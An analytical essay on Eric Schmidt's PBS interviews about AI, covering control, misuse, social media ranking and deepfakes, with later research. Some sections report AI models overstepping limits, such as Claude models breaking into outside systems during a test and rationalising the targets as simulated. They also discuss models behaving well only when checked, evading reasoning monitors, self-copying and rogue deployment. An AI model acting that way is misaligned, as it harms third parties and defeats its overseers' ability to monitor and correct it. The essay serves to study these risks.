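# Eric Schmidt's interviews about AI on Amanpour and Company

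## The interviews, their dates and their background

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. Since then he has advised the US government on technology and written two books about artificial intelligence with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. The journalist and biographer Walter Isaacson has interviewed him at length about AI twice on *Amanpour and Company*, an interview program that PBS and the New York public broadcaster WNET launched with CNN in September 2018. The interviews are PBS's *Fmr. Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the AI Revolution* (2023) and PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024).

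| Date | Interviewer | Introduced by | Length | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Walter Isaacson | Christiane Amanpour | 17 min 52 s | The sudden spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022 |
| 13 December 2024 | Walter Isaacson | Bianna Golodryga, sitting in for Amanpour | 18 min 12 s | *Genesis*, Schmidt's new book with Kissinger and Craig Mundie |

The two men knew each other well. Isaacson had served with Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and had talked about AI with him and Kissinger on a trip to China a few years earlier. Their familiarity shows in the interviews, where Isaacson mostly asks Schmidt to explain things, sometimes supplies the next step of the argument himself, and never brings up Schmidt's business interests.

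The written record of the interviews contains errors. The 2024 transcript misnames Craig Mundie as "Greg Bundy" and gives "COD" for a chatbot that Schmidt lists next to ChatGPT and Gemini, presumably Anthropic's Claude. Some errors affect the meaning. When Isaacson asked whether AI systems ought to have kill switches, Schmidt's answer in the transcript is "We're going to have them", a prediction. In the captions that PBS posted with the video, it is "we're going to have to have them", which is closer to a demand.

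### The 2019 interview, and the search for one in 2021 or 2022

Schmidt had been on the program before, in the episode of 13 May 2019, when Amanpour interviewed him herself. Alan Eagle, a Google director, joined him to promote their book *Trillion Dollar Coach*. The title of PBS's *Eric Schmidt & Alan Eagle on Self-Regulation of Tech* (2019) suggests that the subject was whether the big technology companies could police themselves.

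In the 2019 interview, Schmidt thought the technology companies could deal with harmful material online themselves, and he said it was much better for them to do so. He worried that regulators would write rules around the current problem and miss the real one. Amanpour played a clip of Kamala Harris, then a senator running for president, who called the technology giants a utility that had gone unregulated. Schmidt replied that US law offered no basis for breaking them up and that a breakup would raise costs. He thought a very small share of people did really bad things online, and that the companies needed to get better at catching them. AI came up only as a tool that he hoped would find harmful material automatically. By March 2023 he expected AI to make the same problem worse and wanted some regulation of platforms, so the 2019 interview is a useful starting point even though it isn't about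 AI.

No Schmidt interview on the program from 2021 or 2022 has turned up. The most likely times for one were March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired, published its final report, and November 2021, when his first book with Kissinger came out. PBS's lists of segments for 3 to 8 March and 11 to 15 March don't include him. He is also missing from its lists between 27 October and 3 November, the list for 5 to 17 November, the next one, which runs to 6 December, and the list for 7 to 21 December. A search by name for 2021 found only the interviews of 2023 and 2024.

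The search did not cover 1–2 March, 9–10 March, 16 March to 26 October, or 4 November 2021, or any of the lists for 2022. The gap on 1–2 March is unfortunate because the commission reported on 1 March.

The lists are also incomplete. PBS's *December 16, 2021* (2021) lists five guests for that day's episode, but the segment list includes only one of them, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. (One of the other four was Gavin Schmidt, the NASA climate scientist, not Eric Schmidt.) Eric Schmidt's guest page at PBS includes his 2019 and 2024 interviews but omits the one from 2023, which certainly took place. A missing entry is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that he wasn't on the program.

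PBS's segment dates can also mislead, because they can fall a day after the episode. Gebru was in the episode of 16 December, but PBS lists her segment under the 17th. PBS's *November 2, 2021* (2021) is likewise dated 3 November.

This doesn't seem to have happened with either AI interview. The first segment's date matches PBS's page for the full episode, *March 23, 2023* (2023), and the second's matches PBS's *December 13, 2024* (2024). The content of the second episode also supports its date. Another guest, the former war crimes ambassador Stephen Rapp, spoke of Syrians at prayer services "today", and 13 December 2024 was a Friday.

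One page, from the PBS station WGBH in Boston, gives a different air date, 12 December, but its date field is probably a day early. On another New England station's page for PBS's *May 13, 2019* (2019), the same field gives 12 May, which was a Sunday, and the program airs on weekdays.

These are broadcast dates, and it is not known how much earlier the interviews were taped. The gap can't have been long for the second interview, since Isaacson talks about David Sacks as part of the incoming administration and Donald Trump had named Sacks his AI adviser only on 5 December. PBS's *April 23, 2025* (2025) looks like a later appearance but is a repeat of the December 2024 episode.

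### Schmidt's roles and his books with Kissinger

Schmidt was Google's chief executive and chairman until 2011, then its executive chairman and technical adviser, according to the podcaster Tim Ferriss. In 2017 he co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture that backs talented people early, and in both Isaacson interviews he is introduced by both this role and his Google one.

His government work is at least as relevant to the interviews. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board and then the AI commission, which Congress had set up to study what AI meant for national security (Masters of Scale, *You should be running toward AI*). By the time he came to the program, Schmidt had built the industry's products and spent years telling Washington how to use them to compete. By 2024 he was uneasy about his industry background as a credential. He told Isaacson that Kissinger had been very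 clear that people like Schmidt should not be making the decisions about AI. Schmidt agreed, citing the harms of social media that he and his colleagues had failed to foresee.

*The Age of AI*, which Schmidt and Kissinger wrote with Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT, compares the arrival of AI to the Enlightenment. Isaacson asked about the comparison in 2023, adding that the printing press had spurred the Enlightenment. Schmidt answered that this time people have no philosophy for dealing with an intelligence that is close to theirs in ability but isn't human. He said it reaches its answers differently, seems to understand things people don't, and discovers things nobody knew. People who rely on it will have to accept conclusions they cannot retrace, and he did not know how that would affect people's sense of who they are. He made clear that he did not mean killer robots.

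A skeptic could reply that most patients already take pills without being able to follow their doctor's reasoning. One difference may be that another doctor can follow it. According to Schmidt, nobody could yet do the same for a large AI model, because researchers who looked inside found collections of numbers, and tracing a thought through them was about as hopeless as tracing one through a brain. The book's argument depends heavily on this being true and remaining true, since much of the philosophical problem becomes an engineering problem if researchers learn to read the numbers.

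Schmidt wrote *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) with Kissinger, who worked on it before his death in November 2023, and Craig Mundie, who had a long career at Microsoft. Schmidt now compared the scale of the change to the Reformation. He said the book was about the importance of human dignity, by which he meant the ability to think, be free and live without surveillance. People are used to being "the top dog", he said, and the danger is that computers will end up telling them what to do. The hopeful half of the book starts with polymaths. Schmidt expected that within a few years everyone would carry in their pocket the equivalent of 90 percent of Leonardo da Vinci (a nod to Isaacson, Leonardo's biographer) and of the greatest physicists and chemists, and he said society was not ready for that either. Isaacson quoted the book's closing expression of confidence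 that people can give machines the goodness intrinsic to humanity, then asked whether everyone has that goodness. Schmidt granted that some people are truly evil, but said that the great majority mean well and that he saw no reason why their rules could not be built into computers.

### What he was saying elsewhere in 2021 and 2022

Between the 2019 and 2023 interviews, Schmidt also discussed technological competition with China outside *Amanpour and Company*. He appeared as chairman of the AI commission in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021), a podcast of 17 March that covered how the United States could win the competition, what role government should play, and how to work with other technologically advanced democracies. He was still chairman when he recorded CBS News' *Tech giant Eric Schmidt warns China is catching up to U.S.*, where he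 judged America to be ahead and China likely to catch up within a few years. He had therefore been discussing the rivalry for years before the December 2024 interview, which devotes much of its time to it.

On *GZERO World*, after the commission had reported, he sounded more like the co-author of *The Age of AI*. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he complained that no one was debating the most consequential decision ahead, how people would coexist with this kind of intelligence. He said a handful of individuals wrote clearly about it, but there were no organized groups or meetings. He was exaggerating, since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California in 2017 to draw up principles on such questions. He made a better point by analogy with the internet, which everyone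 in his business had known was coming thirty years earlier, without any idea what problems would follow from connecting everybody. He made nearly the same point about social media to Isaacson in 2024.

Some viewers who remember a 2022 public television interview with Schmidt about AI may be thinking of *Firing Line*, a different PBS program. The episode of 20 May 2022, PBS's *Eric Schmidt* (2022), covers the effect of AI on jobs, medicine and warfare, and in it he says that people need to prepare for the technology's "dark sides". It opens with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Isaacson later brought up in both of his interviews.

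All of this predates ChatGPT. In March 2023 Schmidt said that ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users and that Gmail had taken five years to reach that level.

### How a language model is trained and restrained

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it generate text. Schmidt calls the model at this stage a raw model, and it will try to answer almost anything. The developer then has people grade its answers, trains it further to make the kind they approve of more likely, and usually adds filters before releasing it to the public.

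Schmidt explained machine learning to Isaacson by contrasting it with the programming he grew up with, in which a person tells the computer what to do step by step. Machine learning replaced those instructions with examples. It began with classifiers, which could tell a zebra from a giraffe. Next came reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and which could work out the next move in a complicated game. Language models followed, at a far larger scale. A drawback of the method is that nobody specifies the behavior in advance, so developers have to run the model for a while to see what it does, and then people have to decide which parts are bad.

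Schmidt attributed ChatGPT's success to grading, in which humans told the model "good, bad, good, bad", but he thought this would eventually fail to scale. In 2024 he mentioned another method, used by a company he did not name, which had given its model a constitution, a written set of principles about how to treat things. Anthropic is the company best known for this. He added that developers examine the well-known chatbots carefully after training to remove any "really horrific rough edges". He was much more confident in such restraints than he had been in 2023, when he thought a clever enough model might learn to behave only while someone was checking.

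## Whether people can control AI models, and who might misuse them

Schmidt's fear in 2023 that a model might behave well only under supervision came at the end of a longer argument that began with the size of models. He told Isaacson that new capabilities kept emerging as developers made models bigger, and that nobody had yet figured out how powerful the technology would be. Researchers call such capabilities emergent abilities. For example, a model might be able to do arithmetic that a much smaller one can't, although nobody set out to teach it.

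Some of the suddenness may only reflect how models are tested. If a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, models that improve steadily with size will keep scoring badly and then suddenly score well. Schmidt's argument still holds, because it depends only on developers being bad at predicting what the next model will be able to do.

Nobody knows to look for an ability that nobody chose to give a model, so a lot depends on the people who grade its answers. Schmidt didn't explain why he thought grading would fail to scale. One reason is the number of answers to grade. Another, probably more serious, is that graders have to recognize bad answers, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than they are.

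Graders also can't tell a model that has become safe from one that has only learned what graders like, because they see only the answers, and both models give the same ones. In the PBS transcript, Schmidt asks Isaacson to imagine a model that gets smart enough to give the right answer whenever the checking system is on, and otherwise says "what it really thinks".

He then suggested how this could happen. Training pushes a system to increase a number, its objective function, and he said that a strong enough push toward the most interesting answer might overwhelm the guardrails. Suppose that training gives a model up to ten points for an interesting answer and deducts three for breaking a rule. Training then rewards the model for breaking the rule whenever doing so earns more than three extra points for interest. If the checkers notice only half of the violations, the expected penalty drops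 to 1.5 points. Developers can raise the penalty, but it still applies only to the violations that the checkers notice.

People checking a model could avoid the problem by reading its reasons directly instead of judging its answers, but Schmidt said that nobody could find a thought in the model's numbers. He called these problems unsolved "today", which is a weaker claim than calling them unsolvable. In March 2023, models were already gaining new abilities and people were already grading their answers, but he had no example of a model fooling its checkers and described it only as something "you can imagine".

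### Raw models and the pathogen example

Schmidt said that people who had tried raw models found them very frightening, and he gave as examples requests to build a copy of the 1918 flu virus and to show where to put a bomb in a building. Isaacson asked how to keep such models out of the hands of bad people. Schmidt replied that nobody knew how, because a model could learn to fool its checkers.

That doesn't answer Isaacson, because a terrorist with a raw model doesn't need it to be deceptive. It has no guardrails, and the danger is that it does what he asks. To keep it from him, developers would have to secure the files, decide which models to release and screen customers even if every model were perfectly honest. Misuse and loss of control do overlap, since a product whose guardrails fail is about as dangerous as the raw model underneath. But someone could reasonably worry a lot about terrorists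 and very little about deceptive models. Schmidt leans that way. On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024), about three weeks before his second interview with Isaacson, he said he was much more concerned about "bad humans" than about the killer robots of the movies.

When Isaacson asked in 2023 how AI would change war, Schmidt called biological warfare the biggest short-term concern. He said a group had synthesized many viruses the year before in order to be helpful. It had then used the same program, "the same large language model approach", to work backward and come up with the world's most terrible pathogens. If such technology spread widely, he expected it to allow acts of terrorism that people cannot imagine.

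He was probably describing an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss arms control conference had invited the company to speak about how people could misuse its kind of software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the researchers changed a program that normally penalized toxicity to reward it instead. Within hours, the program had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

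The date fits, since the paper came out in March 2022, and so does the story of a helpful program put to harmful use. Schmidt could easily have heard about it in Washington, because the team briefed the White House science office on its findings, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The other details don't fit, because the program designed chemicals rather than viruses and was a "molecule generator", as Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) call it in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, rather than a large language model. Schmidt was therefore probably, though not certainly, referring to this team.

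If this is the right experiment, his version makes it sound deadlier and closer to ChatGPT than it was. The experiment involved chemicals, which don't spread from person to person the way a pathogen can. Specialists ran the program, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a chatbot could do for an amateur. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, although the researchers warned that companies that synthesize molecules to order face few checks.

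The experiment does support the narrower claim that turning a beneficial system into a harmful one can be quick, and that even experts may overlook the possibility. The researchers said they had never thought of it before the invitation. The experiment is also an example of misuse without any loss of control, since they changed the objective function and the program did what they asked. Their recommendations therefore dealt with people, and included a hotline for reporting suspicious work and an interface that would let developers control who uses a model.

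### Why Schmidt was more confident in 2024

In December 2024 Isaacson again asked about bad people, and Schmidt again answered mostly about models, this time reassuringly. He said AI systems "are under our control" because humans decide how to train them, and he cited the constitution and the examinations after training as evidence.

Schmidt almost certainly meant Anthropic, which had published a method called constitutional AI in December 2022, three months before his first interview with Isaacson. In the original version, the model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and its choices supply the reward for further training. Schmidt said the company had "started" its training with the constitution,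 but in this version the developer uses the principles only after the model has learned to predict text.

This helps with the grading problem, because a machine can compare far more answers than people can, though Anthropic still used human grades for helpfulness. It helps much less with the rest of the 2023 argument. An AI grader also judges what a model produces, so a model could learn to appear to follow the constitution. Examining a model after training is open to the same objection, since Schmidt had imagined that a clever model would pass the examinations. A constitution is also no use against a terrorist with a raw model, which hasn't been through that training. Schmidt gave Isaacson no reason to think that anyone had solved these problems since March 2023.

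He may have meant only current models. On CNN he had said that humans control these things "in the short term", and he was clearly afraid of what might come afterward. He asked what would stop a program once it could rewrite itself, and how anyone would make sure it didn't learn to lie. He said a system built around curiosity and the pursuit of power might begin to set its own objective functions. He also listed events that should cause alarm, such as a system copying itself without permission, or AI agents talking to each other in a language people can't follow. He left all of this out of his reassurance to Isaacson, so anyone who heard only that answer would have thought him calmer about control than he was.

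### The kill switch, AI scientists and superintelligence

When Isaacson asked about HAL and kill switches, Schmidt answered with a thought experiment in which everyone in America has a red button that disconnects their house from the internet. He said people might call that stupid, but asked them to imagine that an adversary had taken over the internet and was using it to attack their house.

This is a reasonable answer to a question about foreign hackers, but HAL's crew was attacked by its own computer. A red button at home would leave a runaway model running in its data center. To stop the model, someone would have to notice the problem, have the authority to shut down a very expensive product, and find every copy. Schmidt predicted "huge monitoring systems", which would help people notice the problem. But a model could make the switch useless by copying itself. Schmidt had expressed a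 fear of such copying on CNN but didn't mention it here.

Earlier in the same interview, he had described a future in which AI would be much harder to control. He found AI's progress at programming both enticing and frightening. He complained that human programmers do whatever they want, whereas a computer will "do exactly what you say". That describes the programming he grew up with, but in 2023 he had explained to Isaacson why machine learning is different.

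In the PBS transcript, Schmidt said that AI scientists, meaning computers that develop AI, would make the slope of progress go "wham". He thought superintelligence would probably appear within the next decade. He said its owner could then apply it to itself to make it smarter and smarter. He mentioned a belief that this would give a country or company a monopoly for decades, but added that "we just don't know".

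This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's confidence about control, unless he was confident only about the present. He was confident because humans make the decisions about training, but AI scientists would take over many of those decisions. The people examining a superintelligent model would also be less intelligent than it, the situation he had worried about in 2023.

### What Anthropic's models did in 2026

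Some of the best evidence on Schmidt's claims about control now comes from Anthropic, whose constitution he had cited. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its products. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

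Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic at first took this mostly at face value, and later said it should not have. Its researchers re-ran the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

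Parts of this come close to what Schmidt had imagined in 2023. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behavior, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Anthropic's audits before release, the kind of careful examination Schmidt relied on in 2024, had not indicated misalignment this severe. Newer models can also recognize a test. In Anthropic's re-creation of the incident, they did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real one.

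Other findings are more encouraging. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most of the re-runs. In the re-creation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably catch this behavior.

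It is less clear whether Schmidt was right about the mechanism. When a model harms strangers to finish an exercise, its objective does seem to have overwhelmed the guardrails. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training. If training had directly rewarded the biased reasoning, one would expect it to have become more common during training, but it did not.

Researchers have made some progress on the opacity that Schmidt described. Anthropic's researchers found weak evidence in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Even weak evidence of this kind is an improvement on 2023. But researchers are still far from being able to read a model's reasons, and the investigators relied mainly on what the models wrote and did.

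Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. This judgment concerns only what the agents could have done, but it is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that the systems are under control.

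### AI that speeds up AI research

Schmidt's prediction of AI scientists has partly come true. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

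The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

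A doubling means that a year's worth of progress takes six months. That is a big change, but Schmidt's "wham" referred to something steeper, in which each improvement speeds up the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that on a naive extrapolation full self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates might be wrong or that bottlenecks might appear. On this evidence, Schmidt's forecast of superintelligence by about the end of 2034 no longer looks especially aggressive.

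Faster research also makes it harder to rely on examining models after training. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic may already have been late to notice a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

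Schmidt seems to have become more alarmed, though the evidence is thin. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Croatian-language news article from September, reports that he said people should turn AI off if it becomes so advanced that they can no longer understand what it is doing. This answers Isaacson's question about kill switches more directly than his reply to Isaacson did, but he may have said it well before the article appeared.

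*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a later quotation, from a social media post of 29 November, in which Schmidt says self-improvement is "occurring now, this month", and that the resulting gains in intelligence are so shocking he can't keep up with them. The post doesn't identify the interview. If the quotation is accurate, Schmidt believes that the process he was asking how to contain in November 2024 has begun.

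## Manipulation, social media and rules for platforms

Schmidt also explains social media in terms of an objective function, but a much simpler one than a language model's. According to the PBS transcript of the 2023 interview, he said that platforms learn what each user likes, build a rough profile and use it to keep the user engaged, because engaged users bring in more money. He said the best way to engage people is to outrage them. When Isaacson remarked that this could destroy politics, Schmidt replied, "Well, it will."

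In December 2024 Schmidt made the argument more simply. He asked Isaacson to imagine that the two of them had founded a company and were unbiased and truthful, but also wanted to maximize revenue. He said their system would still drive people into what he called "caves", because revenue depends on engagement and engagement depends on outrage. If he is right, replacing a partisan owner with a fair-minded one would change little. Schmidt held much the same view before ChatGPT. GZERO's *Beware AI's negative impact on our world* (2022) reports that he blamed algorithms, not China, for polarization on social media.

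The argument holds only if outrage is unusually engaging and what people see in their feeds changes how they feel about each other. Researchers have now tested both claims.

### The "dual evil problem"

In 2023, Schmidt gave an example with two villains, a racist who uses an AI video generator to make a racist video and someone who runs a social network and cares only about making things worse. The racist's computer makes the video well, and then the network's computer, which has learned that outrage is rewarded, makes it even worse. Schmidt also gave a version with two saints, in which a saintly video becomes more saintly, and concluded that the technology pushes everything "to the sides".

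Schmidt's mention of saints doesn't fit the rest of his argument. If outrage earns the most, a platform that maximizes revenue, whoever owns it, will neglect the saint's video and promote the racist's. Schmidt had corrected this by 2024, when he assumed the owners were well-meaning and still arrived at the same bad result.

Schmidt was also vague about how a platform makes a video worse, since a ranking system normally chooses who sees a video and doesn't edit it. But ranking can have the same effect if the platform has many versions of a video to choose from, and generative AI can supply them. Suppose the racist could once make one video a week and had to guess what would enrage people. With a generator he can post fifty versions in an afternoon. The platform shows each to a few users and promotes whichever gets the most replies, even if nobody knows why it worked. In 2024 Schmidt said that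 a computer could now produce a different variant of a show for every viewer. He was illustrating how well AI can program, but a propagandist could use the same ability.

### What experiments on ranking have found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter a month before Schmidt's first interview with Isaacson. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked the user about all of them. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (0.75 among political tweets), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the newest ones.

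This is good evidence that engagement ranking selects angry material. It is less clear whether outrage is the best way to engage people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites a study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a platform that ranks by engagement could promote hostile posts simply because they are political.

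They also ran an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, on whether such posts change how people feel. A browser extension re-ranked users' X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. On a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the other party, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Users also reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but these did not show up in the survey afterward.

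A larger trial bears on the business side of Schmidt's argument. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some algorithms, for example, promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from a range of reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

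So a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time users spend on a platform, and where it does, the reduction may be small. This counts against the claim that even honest owners have no choice. The trial isn't decisive, since time is only a rough proxy for revenue, the extension didn't work on phones, and users of the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences. But Facebook has already chosen to weaken the mechanism. In 2021 it stopped promoting political posts based on how many comments and shares it expected them to get.

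Other researchers have found no effect on polarization. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 Americans on X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Neither feed significantly changed people's party loyalties or their hostility toward the other party. Switching people to the algorithmic feed did shift their views on policy priorities, the investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine in a conservative direction, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Switching people off it had no such effect, apparently because they kept following the activists they had found through it. This may also explain why a large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off, detected no political effects.

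Schmidt told Isaacson in 2023 that "the reason everyone's upset" is that social media is trying to upset them. That claim is much too strong. As Stray and colleagues note, hostility between American parties has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the trend began long before social media feeds existed. Social media probably adds to the hostility, and the experiments may understate how much, because they changed what a few thousand people saw while politicians and influencers kept writing for the old algorithms.

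### AI-made posts and elections

Schmidt also predicted that politicians' opponents would produce false and harmful videos. Some of this has happened. In January 2024, robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. It is harder to find out how common such material is. Some of the best data come from X's Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections.

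*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines 82,076 posts that users had corrected between January 2023 and January 2025, a period that includes the US presidential election. About 7 percent contained AI-generated material. These posts got 16 percent more reposts than other misleading posts, after adjusting for differences in content and in the accounts behind them. The extra reposts fit Schmidt's prediction, but the tone of the posts does not. The AI posts were less often negative (61 percent against 72), less often political (39 against 47) and more often about entertainment. They were also less believable. Many seem to have been spectacle rather than anything like the racist video in Schmidt's example.

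Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, extended the data to January 2026 and found that AI-made images and videos were increasing, with jumps after the release of new generators. AI images were about 1.6 times as common among the most viral posts as among misleading image posts in general. But false captions on real images or videos were still the most common method, accounting for 60 percent of the misleading image posts and 76 percent of the video posts. Miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts, while AI-made posts mostly drew likes. If replies are a sign of outrage, miscaptioned posts provoke more of it than AI-made ones.

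These findings don't show whether AI-made content has changed the result of an election, because neither team measured votes. Both teams also relied on users to spot the fakes, so the most convincing ones may be missing from the data. Software may miss them too, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors became less accurate as generators improved. Still, the evidence offers little support for a prediction as definite as "it will".

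### Whether people believe a video they know is fake

Near the end of the 2023 interview, Schmidt said there was evidence that people who are told a video is false still believe it "at some basic level". Later research mostly supports this claim.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with a total of 673 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer admit to eating meat. About 87 percent of those who saw a deepfake without a warning judged the person guilty based on the video. Among those warned beforehand that the particular video was a deepfake, between 47 and 56 percent still did.

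Many of these people did not believe the video was real. Roughly half of the participants who accepted that it was fake relied on it anyway. This is stranger than what Schmidt described, but it may partly be an artifact of the study's design. The official and his crime were both invented, so some participants may have treated the video as a clue to how the story was supposed to go.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two experiments with 1,250 people each. The experiments used a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it, even when a voiceover told viewers that the witness had fraud convictions. The researchers suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, so they fall back on the accusation because without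 it nobody knows who was responsible.

False warnings can also do damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky labelled a real confession as a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the confession fell from 90 to 66 percent. A guilty politician could get some of the same benefit by calling a genuine recording fake.

### Schmidt's remedies in 2023

In 2019 Schmidt wanted the companies to police themselves. In 2023 he said that some regulation was necessary, and that people would have to know who is on a platform, where content came from and whether someone has altered it, and how the platform decides what to show. He noted that European legislation already covered this, and he expected the United States to need some agreement between government and industry.

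Identifying users is the most troubling of these proposals. Schmidt wanted it so that people could be held responsible for doing something "really outrageous or illegal". The police can often trace lawbreakers already, so the larger change would be for people who are outrageous but break no law, including dissidents, whistleblowers and people writing about an abusive employer or husband. Even if a platform let them post under false names, it would have a list of their real names, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. Such a list would be very useful to dictatorships, which Schmidt himself warned minutes later would use AI to watch and manipulate their citizens. Techdirt, a technology blog that often defends online speech, similarly calls the age checks that California's rules for children's feeds could lead to "privacy-destroying".

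Identifying users also doesn't address how platforms rank content. In the dual evil problem, the platform would still have a financial reason to promote the racist's video even if everyone knew his name.

Knowing where content came from is a better idea, but an "AI-generated" label would miss real pictures with false captions. A record of when and where someone took a picture would catch more of them. Even then, the deepfake experiments suggest many viewers would keep relying on what they had seen.

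Twitter published much of its ranking code about a week after the interview, but Gauthier and colleagues still had to run an experiment with thousands of users to find out how the algorithm affected people's opinions. Researchers need access to data and permission to run trials at least as much as they need the code.

### Human speech, algorithms and Section 230

In 2024 Schmidt put more weight on liability. According to the PBS transcript, he strongly favored protecting human speech, including speech he found terrible, but not "computer algorithm speech", by which he meant a platform's decision to boost a post. He had made the same distinction on GZERO in 2022. It follows from his argument about honest owners, since the racist could still speak but the platform would be responsible for boosting the post.

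Treating recommending posts differently from hosting them is difficult because a platform has to put posts in some order, and choosing what to recommend looks a lot like newspaper editing. A company that could be sued for recommending a post might also stop showing risky posts, and their writers would lose their audience. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) rejects the distinction outright.

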